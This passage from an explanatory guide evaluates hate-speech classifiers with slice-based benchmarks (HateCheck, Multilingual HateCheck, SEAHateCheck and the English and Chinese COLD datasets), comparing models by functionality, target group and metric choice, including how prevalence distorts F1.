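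The results for each functionality show where those false flags came from. Perspective correctly classified only 5 of the 133 cases of negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and it also flagged most counter-speech. Perspective and both BERT models handled profanity well, so they had learned that swear words can appear in both hateful and harmless sentences, but they had not learned the same about slurs or hateful phrases.

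SiftNinja caught only 9 percent of the hate, so it labeled most sentences non-hateful regardless of meaning. Its 96.2 percent accuracy on negated hate, which is non-hateful, therefore doesn't show that it could handle negation. Slurs were the main exception. It caught half of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged most of the reclaimed ones. It caught at most 22.5 percent of the cases in any other hateful functionality.

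### Slices within a slice

The reclaimed slurs can be divided further, by word. The next table counts the cases that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Reclaimed slur | Number | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word with a final "a" | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two forms of the f-slur for gay men | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
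| "Bitch" | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 81 | 32 | 27 | 23 | 15 |

The Davidson model scored 39.5 percent on reclaimed slurs, but it was right about nearly every use of two of these words and wrong about every use of the others. A developer who saw only the slice score might conclude that the model sometimes recognised reclaimed use, when it was probably reacting to the word alone. With 15 to 19 cases for each spelling, small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a split this large.

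HateCheck also compares target groups, using 421 cases per group that differ only in the group's name. The Davidson model labelled 34.9 percent of the cases about women correctly, compared with 69.1 to 73.9 percent for the other six groups. The Founta model did worst on disabled people, at 37.1 percent, followed by women at 52.3 percent. Perspective scored about 80 percent on every group. These cases include both hateful and non-hateful texts, so the figures don't measure how much hate against women the models missed.

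Both BERT models have the same architecture but different weakest groups, which suggests that the training data caused the difference. HateCheck can't confirm this because it tests only a classifier's outputs. The Davidson model's result on women also makes its perfect score on reclaimed uses of "bitch" less impressive, since the model may have rarely treated abuse of women as hate.

These results are now history. The language models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 did far better, though some gaps between groups remained.

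### Two models with different weaknesses

HateCheck can also help in choosing between models. Grace and colleagues ran RoBERTa-offensive and HateXplain on the same cases. RoBERTa-offensive had an overall F1 score of 0.62 and HateXplain had 0.37, which suggests only that RoBERTa-offensive is the better model.

The slices give a more useful comparison. RoBERTa-offensive handled altered spellings much better than HateXplain, which did poorly on them. RoBERTa-offensive was also mostly right about insults, threats and hate phrased as a question or an opinion. But it flagged most counter-speech, such as "I lost all respect for you when you said women are pathetic", while HateXplain labelled most counter-speech correctly.

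A platform where users often disguise abuse would have reason to prefer RoBERTa-offensive. A platform where users often argue with abusers might consider HateXplain, but should first check the model's recall on the hateful cases that the counter-speech quotes. A model that fails to flag "women are pathetic" will probably also fail to flag a sentence that quotes and condemns it, and would then score well on counter-speech for the same reason SiftNinja did.

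### What a pass leaves open

A good score on one functionality shows only that HateCheck did not reveal a weakness there. A classifier may catch a threat with spaces between the letters and still miss threats disguised in other ways. Röttger and colleagues consider it a misuse of HateCheck to conclude from good results that a model is good in general, and they recommend using it to supplement tests on real posts.

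The cases are also much simpler than the posts a platform receives. They average fewer than nine words, and none depends on an earlier message. HateCheck therefore leaves out replies such as "They all deserve it", which could be vicious or innocent depending on the post above. Each hateful functionality isolates one kind of expression, which makes errors easy to interpret but excludes posts that combine several, such as a slur with profanity.

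HateCheck also covers a limited range of groups. The definition of hate speech covers people of every religion and age, but HateCheck has no set of cases about Jewish people or older people. It has none about combinations of groups either, although one interviewee, a Black woman, described receiving abuse that targeted both her race and her gender.

Finally, the list is fixed, so it lacks any slur or coded phrase that has appeared since Röttger and colleagues wrote the cases in three weeks at the end of 2020. The cases are also public, so developers can train on them.

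### Ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the design to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes Perspective, commissioned the work. Sabadin and colleagues used these cases for their comparison of languages.

The suite has 36,582 cases, with 25 to 27 functionalities in each language. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. They also chose seven target groups for each language, so the Hindi groups include lower-caste people. Arabic has cases in Arabizi, an informal spelling with Latin letters and numbers, and Mandarin has cases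 that replace characters with their romanised pronunciation.

Grammar made the templates harder to write in languages such as German. The English word "immigrants" has the same form whether it is the subject or the object of a sentence, but in German the form of a group's name and its article can change with gender, number and grammatical case, so each template needs a more specific blank.

The labels are less certain than in the English version, because the three annotators who reviewed each case disagreed with the intended label more often. The language experts concluded that most of these disagreements came from annotators not following the guidelines, so the team kept every case. The team also published all the annotations, so users can drop the disputed cases and score a classifier on the rest.

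To try out the suite, the team trained XTC, a multilingual model, on tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Its macro F1 was 84.7 percent on held-out Spanish tweets but 69.5 percent on the Spanish test cases. Across the test cases, it scored lowest in Hindi (58.1) and Arabic (59.4) and highest in Mandarin (71.5). The team had not trained it for this task in any of these three languages.

The failures resemble those of the English classifiers. XTC's accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10.0 percent in Hindi to 43.6 percent in Mandarin. On Arabic counter-speech that refers to hate, its accuracy was 9.6 percent. Accuracy on positive statements about a group varied more, from 40.0 percent in Hindi to 81.4 percent in Italian. The model tended to flag too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish and Polish, so changing the threshold the same way for all languages would help some and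 harm others.

The groups XTC did worst on also varied by language. In French, its macro F1 was 56.4 percent on cases about gay people and 70.9 percent on the same cases about women. In Italian it did worst on disabled people, and in Mandarin on Black people. An audit in one language is therefore a poor guide to which groups a model performs poorly on in another. Comparisons between languages are only approximate, because the cases are not translations of one another.

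### A language model on the same tests

A year later, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran GPT-3.5 on the English and multilingual suites. They gave the model a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no answer. It detected more than 90 percent of most kinds of hate in most languages. But it correctly classified less than half of the counter-speech in almost every language, and only 1.4 percent of the Arabic counter-speech that quotes hate.

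For English, Das and colleagues report summary F1 scores of 99.7 on the hateful class and 78.6 on the non-hateful class. Ordinary F1 scores could not differ that much on these cases, because every false flag lowers both precision on the hateful class and recall on the non-hateful class. They may have scored the hateful and non-hateful cases separately, which would leave false flags out of the hateful-class score. The accuracy for each functionality doesn't have this problem.

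GPT-3.5 also gave no usable answer for 3.5 percent of the Arabic cases overall, and for 19 percent of those that contain non-hateful profanity. A slice analysis of a language model should therefore count missing answers separately, since dropping them can make a difficult slice look easier than it is.

### Southeast Asian languages

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 22 functionalities in each. Local experts consulted national laws to decide which groups to include, so the cases for Thailand cover vulnerable workers, and those for the Philippines and Vietnam cover people living with HIV. The team acknowledges that laws can be slow to cover groups that need protection.

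The suite has two parts of very different quality. For the first part, language models drafted translations of 655 English templates, and two native speakers per language corrected or replaced the drafts. Three native speakers then checked each of 16,415 cases, and the team kept 13,579 where all three agreed with the intended label and saw no problem with the wording.

A language model wrote the 19,802 cases in the second part from examples in the first. These sentences are longer and more colloquial, but people checked only 400 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for matching the intended functionality ranged from 0.47 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai. Many of these cases may therefore not test what their slice label indicates, which makes them unsuitable for diagnosing a specific weakness.

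Ng and colleagues tested twelve language models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model and nine open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. All date from June 2024 to January 2025, so newer models may do better. On the human-checked cases, o3-mini had the highest F1 in every language, from 80.2 percent in Thai to 89.0 percent in Indonesian. The four strongest models did worst in Thai, and the other eight did worst in Tagalog.

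The table shows the percentage of cases that the three larger services labelled correctly in three of the languages.

| Language | Cases | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | explicit strong dislike | 96 | 84 | 57 |
| | negated hate | 87 | 85 | 99 |
| | counter-speech that quotes hate | 14 | 19 | 55 |
| | counter-speech that refers to hate | 29 | 40 | 86 |
| Thai | explicit strong dislike | 91 | 90 | 65 |
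| | negated hate | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| | counter-speech that quotes hate | 32 | 17 | 52 |
| | counter-speech that refers to hate | 57 | 37 | 71 |
| Vietnamese | explicit strong dislike | 98 | 92 | 78 |
| | negated hate | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| | counter-speech that quotes hate | 15 | 11 | 28 |
| | counter-speech that refers to hate | 45 | 30 | 61 |

These models handled negated hate well, though Perspective failed on it in 2020. o3-mini also caught nearly all the explicit hate, so its good results on negation can't come from flagging too little. Counter-speech remained difficult, especially when it quotes the hateful sentence in full. DeepSeek did best on counter-speech but missed 43 percent of the most explicit hate in Tagalog, so part of its advantage probably comes from flagging less.

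The prompt may also have contributed to the failure. It defined hate speech as abuse of a protected group and asked for a one-word label, without explaining how to treat a quotation. Testing a prompt with an explicit rule about counter-speech would show how much of the failure comes from the instructions.

Some of the other slices are too small to support conclusions. For non-hateful profanity and for abuse of objects, individuals and unprotected groups, the annotators checked only ten cases per functionality in each of the four languages, so one mistake changes the score by at least ten points.

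The team also trained the nine open models further on existing hate speech datasets, most of them from social media. Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, improved from 83.1 to 88.7 percent F1 in Vietnamese but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 percent on Mandarin cases from an earlier suite for Singapore. Accuracy on counter-speech rose in several languages but often stayed below 50 percent. Some models got worse at recognising implicit hate.

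## Testing with annotated real posts: COLD

Tests on real posts can supplement HateCheck's cases, which were written for testing. *COLD* (Palmer, Carr and colleagues, 2020) provides such a test with 2,016 English posts, most of them tweets. Three annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each post, and the answers determine its slice.

In COLD, offensive language includes hate speech, insults, profanity and anything else that upsets at least some readers. The dataset therefore suits general offensive-language classifiers better than detectors of hate speech alone.

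### Slurs, nominalizations and distancing

The first question is whether the post is offensive. The other three are whether it contains a slur, an adjectival nominalization or distancing. Palmer and colleagues chose these three features because they expected classifiers to misclassify posts that contain them.

A slur degrades people through their group, while an ordinary insult attacks one person. Slurs can also be affectionate, as in "I love all my queer boys!!", which a classifier that reacts to the word alone will flag. COLD treats any slur in an inoffensive post as reclaimed. None of the four questions covers the author's identity, so this category can also include posts by people outside the group, or posts that only discuss the word.

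Adjectival nominalization turns an adjective for people into a noun, as when "Becky is a gay woman" becomes "Becky is a gay", which reduces her to a type. Palmer and colleagues explain that the noun brings in a stereotype of the whole class, much as "a blonde" suggests more than a hair colour. A list of banned words can't catch this, because the same words are neutral as adjectives. The noun also isn't always offensive. For example, in one COLD post a gay teenager says that many gays are depressed.

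Distancing sets the speaker's group apart from another group, often to suggest that the other is worse. "You're pretty for a black girl" has the form of a compliment but implies that black girls usually aren't pretty. Pronouns can also create distance, as when a post contrasts "us" with "them". So can the word "the". "The Americans love their fast food" suggests that the speaker isn't American, while "Americans love their fast food" leaves that open.

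### From four answers to ten categories

For each question, the majority answer of the three annotators counts. A fixed rule then turns the four answers into one fine-grained category.

| Category | Offensive | Slur | Nominalization | Distancing | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive with slur | yes | yes | either | either | 620 |
| Offensive with nominalization | yes | no | yes | no | 201 |
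| Offensive with distancing | yes | no | no | yes | 19 |
| Offensive with both | yes | no | yes | yes | 31 |
| Offensive, other | yes | no | no | no | 81 |
| Reclaimed slur | no | yes | either | either | 392 |
| Inoffensive with nominalization | no | no | yes | no | 141 |
| Inoffensive with distancing | no | no | no | yes | 6 |
| Inoffensive with both | no | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Inoffensive, no cues | no | no | no | no | 525 |

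Every post that contains a slur goes into one of two slur categories, whatever else it contains. If a classifier flags a post that calls people "illegals" and also uses a slur, the slur may be the reason, so the result doesn't show that the classifier recognises the nominalization. Keeping posts with slurs separate avoids this problem in the other slices.

This makes the other slices smaller. Annotators found nominalizations in 500 posts, but 127 of those also contain a slur, so they count only as slur posts. The same is true of 33 of the 89 posts with distancing. Researchers can group the posts differently, because the released data has a separate column for each question. The data also includes each annotator's own answers, according to the *COLD* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models.

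Palmer and colleagues first asked annotators to pick a category directly. Agreement was low and the labels confused people, so they switched to the four simpler questions and used the rule to assign categories.

### How the posts were chosen

Random tweets would contain few reclaimed slurs and even fewer nominalizations, so Palmer and colleagues searched existing datasets for likely candidates. The candidates for both slur categories all came from Davidson's 2017 collection, which crowd workers had already labeled. For offensive slurs, the team searched for 12 words and took the 500 tweets that the most workers had called offensive. For reclaimed slurs, it searched for 10 words and took the 500 that the most workers had called inoffensive. Even so, for most of these 500, two or three workers had chosen offensive and four to six had not. The offensive slurs are therefore mostly clear cases,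 while the reclaimed ones are often contested, which probably explains some of the difference in classifier performance between the two categories.

The nominalizations came from a collection that Robinson, one of the four authors, had built by hand for linguistic research. The team took 400 posts from it, 100 each for "poor", "gay", "female" and "illegal". Many date from the 2016 US election, and some come from forums popular with the far right or with men's rights groups. Because the slice covers only those four words, a classifier that scores well on it could still miss other nominalizations.

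Six linguistics students, all women between 19 and 25, labelled the posts after two training sessions. Their agreement on offensiveness (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.61, compared with 0.93 for HateCheck. It was lower still for nominalizations (0.43) and slurs (0.38).

The low figure for slurs matters most, because whether a post contains a slur determines which half of the scheme it falls into. The team gave the students no list of slurs, so each had to decide whether a word such as "bitch" counts as one. Individual annotators also sometimes changed their minds. When three of them relabelled 100 posts four months later, they repeated their earlier answer on offensiveness 87 to 94 percent of the time.

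### One model, five training sets

Palmer and colleagues fine-tuned the same BERT model on five sets of labels and tested each version on COLD. The models are old now, but the results show how much information a breakdown by category adds to an overall score.

Four of the versions give a binary label. HASOC contains about 5,900 English posts from Twitter and Facebook. OLID-2019 is the Offensive Language Identification Dataset described earlier. Its successor, OLID-2020, has more than 7 million tweets that other classifiers labelled. Kaggle-Toxic contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The table gives the percentage of posts that each version labelled correctly. It omits the six inoffensive posts with distancing, but the totals, calculated here from the category results, include them.

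| Category | Posts | HASOC | OLID-2019 | OLID-2020 | Kaggle-Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive with slur | 620 | 77 | 85 | 87 | 88 |
| Offensive with nominalization | 201 | 40 | 64 | 59 | 40 |
| Offensive with distancing | 19 | 68 | 68 | 79 | 63 |
| Offensive with both | 31 | 45 | 74 | 71 | 23 |
| Offensive, other | 81 | 74 | 79 | 80 | 77 |
| Reclaimed slur | 392 | 21 | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| Inoffensive with nominalization | 141 | 66 | 57 | 65 | 72 |
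| Inoffensive, no cues | 525 | 78 | 73 | 72 | 80 |
| All posts | 2,016 | 61 | 65 | 64 | 64 |

The total for the OLID-2019 model is a weighted average. The model labelled about 527 of the offensive slurs correctly (85 percent of 620), 129 of the offensive nominalizations, 82 of the reclaimed slurs and 383 of the inoffensive posts without cues. The remaining categories add about 182:

(527 + 129 + 82 + 383 + 182) / 2,016 = 1,303 / 2,016 ≈ 65%

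The same model was 79 percent accurate on held-out posts from its own dataset. Most of the drop in accuracy on COLD comes from one category, reclaimed slurs. Without them, the model would be 75 percent accurate on COLD.

The totals are just as poor a guide to choosing between models. The totals for OLID-2019 and Kaggle-Toxic differ by less than one point, yet the OLID-2019 model caught 64 percent of the offensive nominalizations and the Kaggle-Toxic model caught 40 percent. Their totals were close because the Kaggle-Toxic model flagged fewer inoffensive posts.

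Recall on offensive nominalizations also needs to be compared with how often the model flags inoffensive ones. The HASOC model flagged 40 percent of the offensive nominalizations and 34 percent of the inoffensive ones, so it barely distinguished them. The OLID-2020 model did better but still poorly, flagging 59 percent of the offensive ones and 35 percent of the inoffensive ones.

The fifth version used HASOC's finer labels: hate, offensive, profanity and none. It labelled 65 percent of the reclaimed slurs as profanity, which HASOC defines as swearing that isn't abusive. The classifier isn't useful whether profanity counts as offensive or acceptable. If it counts as offensive, the model flagged about 70 percent of the reclaimed slurs and 72 percent of the offensive ones. If it counts as acceptable, the model flagged 5 percent of the reclaimed slurs but only 26 percent of the offensive ones.

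### How much depended on the slur

All four binary models flagged most posts with a slur, whatever the post meant. They wrongly flagged 79 to 86 percent of posts with reclaimed slurs, including one about "so many pretty bitches coming to my birthday dinner". Merging COLD's categories for the OLID-2019 model shows the effect of the slur more directly.

| Posts | Offensive posts flagged | Inoffensive posts flagged | Difference |
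|---|---|---|---|
| With a slur | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| Without a slur | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

The model separated offensive from inoffensive posts moderately well when they contained no slur, but hardly at all when they did. The clear offensive cases should, if anything, have made this comparison easier and the contested reclaimed ones harder, but a difference of only six points suggests that the slur outweighed nearly everything else in the post.

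A crude rule makes a useful comparison. Suppose a program flags every post that the annotators marked as containing a slur and passes all the others. It would get all 620 offensive slurs right, along with the 672 inoffensive posts without slurs:

(620 + 672) / 2,016 ≈ 64%

That is within a point of the best BERT model. The models did more than apply this rule, since they caught about three quarters or more of the "other" offensive posts, which contain no slur. But they also flagged enough harmless posts to cancel out this gain.

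Grace and colleagues later found much the same pattern when they used OLEA to test their RoBERTa model on COLD. The model was 64 percent accurate overall. It did well on offensive slurs but poorly on reclaimed slurs and offensive nominalizations, so they concluded that it relies too much on slurs.

The RoBERTa result is only partly independent confirmation, because the model's developers tuned it on the same 2019 OLID data that Palmer and colleagues used for one of their BERT models. That BERT model's recall and specificity on COLD, 79 and 51 percent, nearly match the RoBERTa model's. The shared training data may explain the resemblance, in which case a different pre-trained model would not be enough to fix the weakness.

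### Reclaimed slurs since 2020

On the evidence so far, newer systems have not solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested Perspective and eight systems built on language models, including GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. About half the posts came from Twitter and the rest from older hate speech datasets. Annotators from the communities concerned judged whether each slur was reclaimed, assuming that the post's author belonged to the group.

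Agreement between a system's labels and the majority judgement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. WildGuard, a model built to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post. Since 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed, always answering "reclaimed" would have been 59 percent accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation exceeded that accuracy, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. None of these models is current, so the best systems of late 2026 may do better.

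As in HateCheck, the results varied by word. Agreement was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative.

The labels may account for part of this. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who created the dataset, report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that annotators from the same community often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.15 for the f-slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The n-word, on which annotators agreed least, was also the word on which the systems agreed least with them. With labels this uncertain, even a very good classifier could not match the majority closely, but that doesn't excuse a system that flags every reclaimed post.

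### The distancing slice

COLD's slice for distancing failed because it contained too few posts. Palmer and colleagues gathered 500 candidate posts by searching for grammatical patterns, such as an adjective followed by "for a" and a group, or a contrast between "us" and "them". They checked the results by hand before sending posts to the annotators, who found distancing in only 89 posts in the whole dataset. After the slur rule moved some of these into other categories, 19 posts remained in the category for offensive distancing alone. Each of them changes a model's score by about five percentage points, so the models' scores of 63 to 79 percent are very weak evidence of how well they classify such posts.

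To find out what had gone wrong, two authors labelled 98 of the candidates themselves. They agreed on 56 (57 percent), finding distancing in 38 posts and none in 18. In 32 of the 42 disagreements, the same author saw distancing and the other did not.

That is hardly better than chance. The counts imply that one author answered yes for 70 posts and the other for 48, so random answers at those rates would have matched about 49.6 percent of the time:

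κ = (0.571 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496) ≈ 0.15

The search had brought in irrelevant posts, such as "Time to see these girls finally cook", about a television cooking contest. Neither author saw distancing in that post, but they disagreed about another on the same show, which joked about what "these girls" should know about sausages. Each author seems to have had a consistent idea of distancing, but their ideas differed. Both had helped to train the student annotators, who may therefore have received conflicting guidance.

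Oddly, the students' kappa for distancing was 0.76, the highest of the four questions. Palmer and colleagues attribute this to how rarely anyone chose the label, although kappa is supposed to correct for that. The students' figure may also be higher because it covers the whole dataset, including many posts in which nobody would suspect distancing, while the authors looked only at candidates for it. High agreement across a dataset can therefore hide a category that its designers can't apply consistently. Having two people label fifty or a hundred likely examples before the main annotation begins would reveal the problem with little effort.

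### Real posts compared with written cases

Testing on COLD shows where a classifier fails on text that people really post. The main advantage of real posts is that nobody has tidied them up. They contain slang, jokes, misspellings and several phenomena at once, and they use words in ways a researcher might not think of.

Failures are harder to explain with COLD than with HateCheck's contrasts, because COLD's slices differ in many ways at once. The slur posts are tweets from a collection built with a hate lexicon, while most of the nominalizations come from other sources and often concern politics. A model that does worse on nominalizations may be struggling with the grammar, the topic or the source. The labels are also noisier, and the slices range from 620 posts to none because researchers can only label what they find.

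COLD also does not measure how a classifier would perform on a platform. Palmer and colleagues chose the posts so that about half were offensive and nearly a fifth contained reclaimed slurs, so the total of 65 percent reflects that mixture.

COLD doesn't record target identity, so it can't be used to test whether a model misses more abuse of one group than of another. Most of its posts come from Davidson's 2017 collection, which researchers have often used for training. Palmer and colleagues avoided training on any dataset that COLD drew posts from, and later users need to check their own training data for the same overlap.

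The two kinds of test work well in sequence. COLD can show that a model flags reclaimed slurs in real posts, and contrasting examples written for the test can then help establish whether the word itself is the cause.

### The Chinese dataset with the same name

Another benchmark, also called COLD (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), contains 37,480 Chinese-language comments about race, gender and region, collected from the platforms Zhihu and Weibo. The two datasets share only a name and a general subject, so a score "on COLD" can't be interpreted without knowing which one was used.

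Deng and colleagues labelled most of the training data semi-automatically. A classifier sorted comments into groups by how offensive they seemed, and people checked about 10 percent of each group. If at least 90 percent of the checked labels were right, the whole group went into the training set as it was. Otherwise, annotators relabelled all of it. Three annotators labelled each of the 5,323 test comments, with a kappa of 0.82 for agreement on whether a comment was offensive.

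Only the test set has finer categories. They divide offensive comments into attacks on individuals and attacks on groups, and inoffensive comments into anti-bias speech and everything else. Anti-bias speech opposes prejudice or describes it neutrally, as when a commenter from Henan defends people from the province against a stereotype. It overlaps with counter-speech but doesn't have to be a reply.

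Deng and colleagues compared their BERT detector with Baidu's commercial text filter and with a model trained on English comments that they had machine-translated into Chinese. The table gives the percentage of comments each labelled correctly.

| Category | Comments | Deng's detector | Baidu | Translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on individuals | 288 | 79.5 | 28.5 | 69.8 |
| Attacks on groups | 1,819 | 85.5 | 21.4 | 71.9 |
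| Anti-bias speech | 668 | 38.3 | 83.1 | 37.1 |
| Other inoffensive | 2,548 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 56.0 |
| All | 5,323 | 81.1 | 63.1 | 59.8 |

The detector was 81 percent accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 62 percent of the anti-bias comments, a failure much like the one on reclaimed slurs in English. Anti-bias comments make up about a fifth of the inoffensive comments but account for 60 percent of the detector's false flags. Baidu's filter got most of them right, but mainly because it flagged so little. It missed more than 70 percent of the attacks in both categories, and a filter that never flagged anything would have been 60 percent accurate overall.

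Many of the anti-bias comments that the detector misclassified first acknowledge a prejudice and then reject it. One says that women often face discrimination at work, "but I don't think it's right". The annotation guidelines include an offensive comment with the reverse order, whose author claims to oppose racism and then expresses disgust at black people. The label depends on the second half of each comment, so a classifier that reacts mostly to the mention of prejudice will get at least one wrong.

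The subcategories still leave out a distinction that matters on other platforms. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a RoBERTa model on the Chinese COLD and tested it on 500 posts from each of four platforms. The model's error counts imply an accuracy of about 82 percent on COLD's test set. On the new posts, accuracy ranged from 59 percent on Tieba to 71 percent on Weibo, even though some of the training data came from Weibo.

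The main cause was implicit offence, such as sarcasm and metaphor without any abusive word. On the platform Xiaohongshu, most offensive posts were implicit, and the model missed 144 out of 168. Its accuracy there was 65 percent, slightly below the 66 percent that a model would get by flagging nothing. COLD's categories record whom a comment attacks but not how openly, so results on its test set could not have shown this weakness separately.

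## Scoring the slices and judging the gaps

Every functionality in HateCheck and every fine-grained category in COLD contains examples of only one class, so accuracy on it is either recall or specificity. Other common metrics make little sense on such slices.

Software may still report an F1 score for such a slice. In a hateful slice no flag can be wrong, so precision is 1 and F1 is just recall on a different scale:

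F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

On a slice containing only offensive texts, a recall of 0.80 becomes an F1 of 0.89, a higher number for the same result. A slice containing only acceptable texts has no true positives, so F1 for the offensive class is zero if the classifier flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing. AUC is undefined for both kinds of slice because it compares the scores of offensive texts with those of acceptable ones. Grace and colleagues mark the categories in their HateCheck charts as hateful, non-hateful or mixed, so readers can tell whether a bar shows recall, specificity or a blend of the two.

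Combining COLD's two slur categories gives 1,012 posts with both labels, so F1 means something there. The OLID-2019 model that Palmer and colleagues trained caught about 527 of the 620 offensive posts, missed 93, and wrongly flagged about 310 of the 392 reclaimed slurs:

F1 = 2 × 527 / (2 × 527 + 93 + 310) ≈ 0.72

That score is less impressive than it may look, because a rule that flags every post with a slur has an F1 of 0.76. When most texts in a slice are offensive, an F1 score is hard to interpret without comparing it with the score for flagging everything. For HateCheck as a whole, that baseline is 0.81.

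### How prevalence changes F1

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Among 1,000 posts of which half are offensive, it catches 400 and wrongly flags 50. If only 100 of the 1,000 are offensive, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 90, so most of its flags are now wrong. With π for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

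F1 = 2π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f* + π)

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All three rows use the same classifier, so an F1 gap between two slices may reflect only a difference in how many offensive texts they contain.

This can happen even in a carefully built test set. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) counts 373 hateful and 178 non-hateful cases about gay people in HateCheck, but 357 and 106 about immigrants. A classifier that caught 80 percent of the hate against each group and wrongly flagged half of the harmless cases would have an F1 of 0.78 for gay people and 0.82 for immigrants. It would appear to work better for immigrants even though its error rates were the same for both groups.

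Recall and specificity don't depend on prevalence because each uses texts with only one gold label. They are the right figures to compare across slices, along with the number of texts behind each. If a report needs one number per slice, it can use balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on prevalence either. All three measures can still change if the kinds of hateful or harmless texts differ between slices.

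### Recall compared with specificity

Grace and colleagues conclude from a chart of accuracy by target identity that their RoBERTa model recognises hateful speech better when it targets an identity than when it doesn't. HateCheck can't show this because none of its cases without a target identity is hateful. Willats and colleagues count 292 such cases, made up of 100 cases of non-hateful profanity and 192 of abuse aimed at objects, individuals and unprotected groups. Accuracy on these cases is specificity, while accuracy on the cases about a group is mostly recall, since three quarters of them are hateful. A model that flags a lot of text as hateful will therefore appear to recognise hate better when there is a target identity, even if it can't tell hateful text from non-hateful text.

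A fairer comparison uses only non-hateful cases. Röttger and colleagues published enough detail to make this comparison for the four classifiers they tested. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | All cases about a group (3,436) | Cases with no target (292) | Non-hateful cases about a group (873) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Davidson) | 62.8 | 67.1 | 25.5 |
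| BERT (Founta) | 58.7 | 78.1 | 38.6 |
| Perspective | 75.8 | 87.0 | 35.3 |
| SiftNinja | 27.6 | 99.7 | 82.2 |

In the first two columns of figures, Perspective appears to do 11 points worse on cases about a group than on other cases. Among non-hateful cases alone, the difference is 52 points. The same columns overstate the gap for SiftNinja, which shrinks from 72 points to about 17 among non-hateful cases because most of it came from SiftNinja's failure to catch hate. These gaps among non-hateful cases are differences in specificity, but the group's name may not be the cause, since only the cases about a group include counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

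### Equal accuracy for every group

Similar HateCheck scores across target groups are not good evidence that a classifier treats the groups equally. Wang and Song report that 325 of the 421 templates used for every group are hateful and 96 are not, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 77 percent on every group, and one that flagged nothing would score 23 percent. Perspective's scores, all between 79.6 and 80.8 percent, are only slightly above the first figure. SiftNinja's, which range from 23.0 to 27.6 percent, are close to the second.

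Very different error rates can also produce the same accuracy, as two invented groups show:

| | Hateful cases caught | Harmless cases passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 309 of 325 (95%) | 28 of 96 (29%) | 80% |
| Group B | 260 of 325 (80%) | 77 of 96 (80%) | 80% |

The classifier misses four times as much hate against group B as against group A, and it wrongly flags far more harmless texts about group A. Because hateful cases outnumber harmless ones by 3.4 to 1, the two groups have equal accuracy if a 10-point gap in recall is offset by a 34-point gap in specificity in the opposite direction.

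Accuracy sets limits on recall, and sometimes they are narrow enough to be useful. The Davidson BERT model labelled 147 of the 421 cases about women correctly. Even if all 147 were among the 325 hateful cases, its recall would be only 45 percent. For trans people, the group with the next lowest score, it labelled 291 cases correctly. At most 96 of those were harmless, so it identified at least 195 of the 325 hateful ones, or 60 percent. Its recall was therefore at least 15 percentage points lower for women than for any other group. The same calculation puts Perspective's recall between about 74 and 100 percent for each group, so there could still be a large gap between groups. Scoring the hateful and harmless templates separately, as Wang and Song do, removes the need for such bounds.

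### Measures that need no threshold

Some researchers prefer measures that use a classifier's raw scores instead of its labels, because different customers of a service may choose different thresholds or use the scores to sort posts. The simplest such measure is AUC, calculated separately for the texts about each group, but it can miss an obvious bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example with comments that contain the words "tall", "average" or "short". The model gives much higher scores to all comments with "short", toxic or not. For each word, it still ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, so AUC is 0.93 for all three. When the comments are combined, AUC drops to 0.79 because harmless comments with "short" score higher than toxic comments with the other words.

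Dixon and colleagues proposed pinned AUC to show which group is affected. It mixes a sample of comments about group *t* with an equally large sample from the whole dataset, *D*, and calculates AUC for the mixture:

pinned AUC = AUC(sample of *Dₜ* + sample of *D*)

In their example, this gives 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

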